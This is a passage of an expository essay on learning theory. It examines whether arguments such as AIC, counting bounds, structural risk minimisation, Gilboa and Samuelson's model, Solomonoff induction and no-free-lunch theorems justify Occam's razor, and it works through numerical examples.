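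Networks can generalise even when they have enough parameters to memorise the whole training set. Over a range of sizes above that threshold, they became accurate on new problems as soon as they had mastered the training set. Only considerably larger networks memorised the answers first and generalised later, a delay that researchers call *grokking*. Networks that were much too small learned neither the training problems nor the rule. Some networks just below the threshold solved almost all the problems, old and new, which they could do only by using the rule. So a shortage of memory can rule out memorising, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will find the rule.

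Song and Ye explain the results by the difference in speed between learning a rule and memorising answers. They timed how long each network took to learn the rule and to memorise random answers with the same information content. Memorising slowed down sharply as the data filled more of the network's capacity. By their fitted formula, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data when the answers would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A network that is far from full may therefore learn the rule first because memorising takes longer.

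Across ten primes, the size at which memorising became the faster process closely tracked the size at which delays began in every run, although the delays typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. The formulas also implied that no network of any size would consistently memorise first for primes above about 168. This held at 193, 197 and 199, but there were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. The relation needs recalibrating for each training set-up, and nobody has yet tested it on data that mix a rule with noise.

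## What arguments for Occam's razor establish

Mingard and colleagues found that a network with a strong preference for simple functions predicted well when the target was simple and badly when it was complex. Anyone who recommends Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, therefore needs a better argument than its success on simple targets. The usual arguments support different claims, which people often run together:

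- Simple hypotheses are more often true.
- Simple hypotheses predict new data better, whether or not they are true.
- Choosing simple hypotheses is a sound policy, even if the world is complex.

The claim about truth doesn't help a learner that knows the truth is not among the hypotheses it can choose, because all of those hypotheses are false. Such a learner needs one of the other two claims.

### Are simple hypotheses more often true?

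One argument for this claim uses no facts about the world. A learner that spreads a total probability of 1 over infinitely many rival hypotheses can give at most 100 of them a probability of 1% or more. However small the threshold, only finitely many hypotheses can reach it, so all hypotheses beyond some length must fall below it. Such hypotheses always exist, because only finitely many are shorter than any given length.

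But "sufficiently long" can mean any length. A prior that puts nearly all its probability on programs of exactly a million bits also satisfies the argument. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the 65-bit account of the noisy pattern is more probable than a particular 4,755-bit program.

A simpler family of curves can be less probable than a more complex one. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the true curve is a line" can't be more probable than "the true curve is a parabola". The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober made this point in 1994 and concluded that simplicity must matter for some reason other than truth.

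### Forster and Sober on predictive accuracy

Their reason was prediction, and they relied on AIC, which estimates a model family's accuracy on new data by subtracting one nat per parameter from its best log-likelihood.

Suppose the best straight line gives 100 points a log-likelihood of −150 nats and the best 10th-degree polynomial gives them −144. Subtracting one nat per coefficient, two for the line and eleven for the polynomial, gives estimates of −152 and −155. The line fits worse but should predict better, and this can happen even if the true curve bends.

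Forster and Sober also raised a difficulty for their own argument. After seeing the data, someone can define a family that contains only one curve, a polynomial that passes through every point. This family has no adjustable parameters, so it receives no penalty. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, discusses the same problem for machine learning methods and replies that their guarantees cover only families that the learner chose before seeing the sample.

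That reply seems right, but it also shows that the argument applies only to repeated sampling from families fixed in advance. Sterkenburg reports a consensus among philosophers that it can't explain, for instance, why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. The penalty of one nat per parameter also assumes that the family contains a distribution close to the true one. AIC chose the number of features badly in the regression with half its points at zero, where the assumption about noise was wrong. A learner that knows its families are wrong can still expect extra parameters to reduce accuracy, but it can't rely on one nat per parameter as an estimate of how much.

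### A bound from counting short hypotheses

A different argument doesn't require any hypothesis to be true or nearly true. Suppose each case has one of two labels and a hypothesis is a program that assigns labels to cases. The learner sees n independent cases from one source. A hypothesis's *observed error* is the share of these cases it gets wrong, and its *true error* is its probability of getting a new case wrong.

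1. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the probability that the true error exceeds the observed error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
2. The learner chooses after seeing the data, so it needs a guarantee that covers all its hypotheses at once. Allow each hypothesis of code length L a failure probability of δ · 2^−L. In a prefix code the shares 2^−L add up to at most 1, so the probability that any hypothesis fails is at most δ.
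3. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^−L and solving for ε gives the margin for each hypothesis.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of every length L therefore satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Code length | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 4,750 bits | 0.41 |
| 7,200 bits | 0.50 |

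At 7,200 bits the margin is 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, so the bound is useless even for a hypothesis that fits every case.

A hypothesis can predict well even when its margin is too large for the bound to guarantee it. Suppose a 100-bit rule gets 10% of cases wrong, both in the sample and outside it. A longer hypothesis adds to this rule a list of 150 exceptions from the sample. Each exception takes 31 bits, enough to pick out one case among two billion, so the longer hypothesis takes 4,750 bits in total. Its observed error is 8.5%, but its true error is still practically 10%, because the listed cases hardly ever recur. The two predict almost equally well, but the bound puts the short rule's error below 16% and the longer hypothesis's only below 49%.

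The derivation also uses no property of the short programs except that there are few of them. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, traces this observation to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Any set with equally few hypotheses would have given Pearl the same results. Daniel Herrmann later made the point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of deliberately complicated hypotheses and gets a parallel guarantee. The bound depends on the learner committing in advance to a small number of candidates, and preferring short programs is one way to do that.

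This is still the most useful result so far for a learner that can't represent the truth, because the ceiling on error also applies to false hypotheses. But it requires independent cases from a source that stays the same, which a single history of a changing system doesn't provide. Sterkenburg warns that the 95% is the probability, before sampling, that all the bounds will hold, not the probability that the bound holds for the particular hypothesis the learner ends up with.

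### Preferring short hypotheses as a policy

If each hypothesis has an upper bound on its error, a natural policy is to choose the one with the lowest bound, which means minimising observed error plus the margin. This is a special case of *structural risk minimisation*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s. Their general method ranks whole families of hypotheses and penalises each family for its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

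Suppose the truth is too complex for the learner, and its two best candidates are a 100-bit hypothesis with a true error of 20% and a 2,000-bit hypothesis with a true error of 5%. The margins make the learner prefer the shorter hypothesis until it has seen about 18,000 cases, when it typically switches to the longer one. It can switch without changing its beliefs about how simple the world is. Sterkenburg quotes Grünwald's remark that such a strategy can be clever or stupid, but not true or false.

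The policy comes with a guarantee. With high probability, the chosen hypothesis has a true error no greater than

the minimum over all hypotheses of (true error + 2 × margin),

where the margin is slightly larger than before because the bound now has to hold in both directions. As n grows, the margin of any fixed hypothesis shrinks to zero, so the learner does about as well as the best hypothesis it has.

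A two-part code cannot guarantee this. In the example based on Grünwald and Langford's result, minimum description length kept selecting lucky guessers with a true error of 20% over a classifier with an error of 10%. Each lucky guesser fitted the sample perfectly and took about 0.4 bits per case to state. Its margin therefore stays at √(0.4 ln 2 / 2), or about 0.37, however many cases there are. Its ceiling stays at 37% while the better classifier's falls towards 10%, so structural risk minimisation eventually selects the better classifier. The penalty works here because it limits the quantity the learner is meant to reduce, whereas a two-part code measures everything in bits.

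Sterkenburg's 2026 paper bases its defence of the razor on this guarantee. To get such a guarantee for a very rich set of hypotheses, a learner must divide the set into ranked parts and sometimes accept a worse fit from a part with a lower penalty. Sterkenburg concedes that nobody has proved this for every method with a similar guarantee, and he mentions cross-validation as a possible exception. The guarantee is also relative to the best hypothesis in the set. If that hypothesis is wrong 40% of the time, the learner's error will end up near 40%, although the observed error should usually reveal this.

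### Reasoners with unlimited powers

Structural risk minimisation protects a learner that has too little data against overfitting. Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, argue that a learner needs something like Occam's razor even if it has unlimited data, memory and computing power.

They imagine two commuters, Sally and Lisa, who check in successive 12-hour periods whether a bus is running and record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally adopts the simplest rule that fits and expects the alternation to continue. Lisa, who cares only about fit, adopts the rule that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128. Her rule fits the data as well as Sally's does, but it leads her to expect 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 next.

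In the general model, a theory is a rule that predicts the next symbol from all the earlier ones. The true process is deterministic and belongs to an infinite list of theories, and for any finite record, some theory on the list fits perfectly. One learner always uses the first theory on its list that fits. Each wrong theory ahead of the true one either makes a wrong prediction and is permanently discarded, or never makes one. In the long run, this learner is therefore right 100% of the time. The other learner treats all perfectly fitting theories alike. At every step, some of them predict 0 and others predict 1, so it is right only half the time, even if it sometimes picks the true theory.

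The proof works for any ordering that places finitely many theories ahead of each one. Gilboa and Samuelson acknowledge this, and accept that the ordering could reflect plausibility or a Bayesian prior instead of simplicity. An ordering isn't even necessary, because a learner that picks theories at random also succeeds if it keeps each theory until that theory fails and if every theory has a fixed positive weight in the draw. So the model establishes only that fit alone can't guide prediction, which is weaker than the razor. The result also concerns only the long run. A true theory of 65 bits could have around 2^65 theories ahead of it, each of which may cause a mistake.

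When the data are noisy, the simplest adequate theory no longer fits best, so preferring it means accepting a worse fit. If one symbol in ten is flipped at random, a learner that requires a perfect fit will eventually discard the true theory. The learner has to tolerate errors, for example by choosing the simplest theory that has been right at least 85% of the time.

Tolerance isn't quite enough either. Gilboa and Samuelson construct a group of simple theories in which whichever one the learner is using predicts wrongly, while the others predict correctly and improve their records. The learner is then right only 10% of the time. They fix this by favouring theories that have met the standard consistently over a long period. Accuracy then approaches the best possible 90% as the required standard rises towards 90% and the learner ignores more of each theory's early record.

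If the true process isn't on the learner's list, very little of this holds. The learner can still get about 50% accuracy by guessing at random whenever its record falls slightly below chance. Gilboa and Samuelson also prove that for every computable way of choosing theories, some computable process keeps the learner's accuracy at 50% or less. As in Legg's construction, the process computes the learner's prediction and outputs the opposite.

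### Does Solomonoff's theory justify the razor?

Solomonoff induction looks like a stronger defence of Occam's razor. It favours short programs, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth whichever of these sources produced the data.

*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) shows that this argument is circular. The mixture over programs is equivalent to a mixture over distributions, so preferring short programs is the same as assuming that a program can approximate the source's probabilities from below. The convergence theorem makes the same assumption. Together, the equivalence and the theorem establish that a predictor that assumes a computable source succeeds if the source is computable.

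Sterkenburg finds inconclusive the reply that all proofs draw out what their premises contain and that this one at least connects compression with success. The reason is that compression isn't a fixed feature of these predictors. Every such mixture can be written with weights that favour hypotheses of low Kolmogorov complexity, but the same mixture can also be written with quite different weights. The preference for simplicity therefore comes partly from how we describe the predictor, not from what it predicts.

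The circularity does not weaken the guarantee that a mixture's code length nearly matches that of its best hypothesis. A bounded learner can rely on this guarantee even if its mixture omits the true hypothesis, but in that case it has no guarantee of a small squared error.

### Simplicity depends on the language

All these arguments leave the learner to choose a code, a list or a division into families. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite data, one can put any finite set of hypotheses that fit them in any order of length by choosing a suitable universal language. No language is simplest in itself either, because each one makes its own descriptions short and needs extra code to translate into the others.

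The standard reply is that description lengths in two given languages differ by at most a constant. Suppose a hypothesis takes 100 bits in one language and 300 in another. With 10,000 cases, its margin in the counting bound is 0.06 in the first language and 0.10 in the second. With a million cases, the margins are 0.006 and 0.010, so the choice of language hardly matters. Muhlstein's theorem is compatible with this because it lets the language vary after the data are fixed. A learner that chooses a language before seeing the data keeps its guarantee, but if the language is unsuitable, the guarantee can be very weak at realistic sample sizes.

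Another reply is to measure the simplicity of families of hypotheses instead of single hypotheses. The *VC dimension* of a family is the size of the largest set of cases to which its members can give every possible combination of labels. It doesn't depend on how the members are written down. It also shows a weakness of counting parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are sets of points of every size on which any labels can be matched by choosing α. Sterkenburg considers VC dimension a robust measure of simplicity, but it can't rank two individual programs, and the learner still has to decide which families to consider.

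If a learner can't run the true laws, its choice of language may matter more than its preference for short descriptions within that language. In the Game of Life, for example, an account of moving and colliding objects is long if the learner has to specify every object cell by cell, but short if the language already has words for those objects.

### No method wins in every world

Suppose a learner has to label three new cases and all eight combinations of labels are equally likely. Any prediction then gets 1.5 labels right on average. The same reasoning applies to any number of new cases, so if all possible worlds are weighted equally, Occam's razor does no better on average than a preference for complexity. David Wolpert is well known for such results, which are called *no-free-lunch theorems*.

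In an earlier paper, *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, Wolpert (1990) doubts that anyone can prove the razor from first principles, because its usefulness depends on the problems our universe presents. He ties it instead to the expectation that guesses improve with more data. He defines the simplest guess as the one that the learner's possible hypotheses make most often. If their average guess approaches the truth as data accumulate, their most common guess should approach it too. His argument does not use code length, which he considers irrelevant in itself to accuracy.

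Weighting all worlds equally is also a strong assumption, because it treats every label as an unpredictable coin toss. The counting bound holds even in such a world. Every hypothesis there has a true error of 50%, so with 10,000 cases there is at least a 95% chance that no 100-bit hypothesis has an observed error below about 44%. If a learner is limited to short hypotheses, its high observed error will show that it has learned nothing. If it allows hypotheses of any length, it can fit every label, and the resulting low observed error can be mistaken for success.

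### When the truth is long

A preference for short hypotheses might still mislead a learner whose world is complex. In a 2022 paper that Sterkenburg discusses, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared guarantees for finding the right family of hypotheses with and without such a preference. The preference improved the guarantee when the truth was in the simple family and worsened it when the truth was in the complex family. Sterkenburg points out that the guarantees are upper limits on the data required, so they don't prove that the preference slows learning in a complex world.

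The philosopher John Norton concludes more generally that "simplicity" merely stands in for background facts about the subject. Sterkenburg answers that a learner can have reason to rank its hypotheses and weigh fit against rank without knowing that the ranking matches the world. Both seem to be right about different things, because the guarantee holds for any ranking fixed in advance, but how soon it becomes useful depends on whether good hypotheses rank highly.

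The example with two candidates shows how ranking hypotheses badly can hurt a learner. At 10,000 cases, the learner uses the 100-bit hypothesis and is wrong 20% of the time, although the 2,000-bit hypothesis would be wrong only 5% of the time. But the sample gives the learner little protection against choosing a 2,000-bit hypothesis that is worse than the 100-bit one. If the 2^2,000 or so hypotheses of that length each had a true error of 24% and made their mistakes independently, the best-fitting one would get only about 5% of the sample wrong by chance.

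Knowing that the truth is long, or out of reach, doesn't change this, because the learner still doesn't know which long hypothesis to choose. Abu-Mostafa's two learners both knew that their target was a 10th-order polynomial, and the one who fitted a 2nd-order curve predicted far better. More specific knowledge does help. A learner that knows which routine generates the flips in the noisy pattern can give that routine a short codeword before the data arrive, and the razor then no longer counts against the routine.
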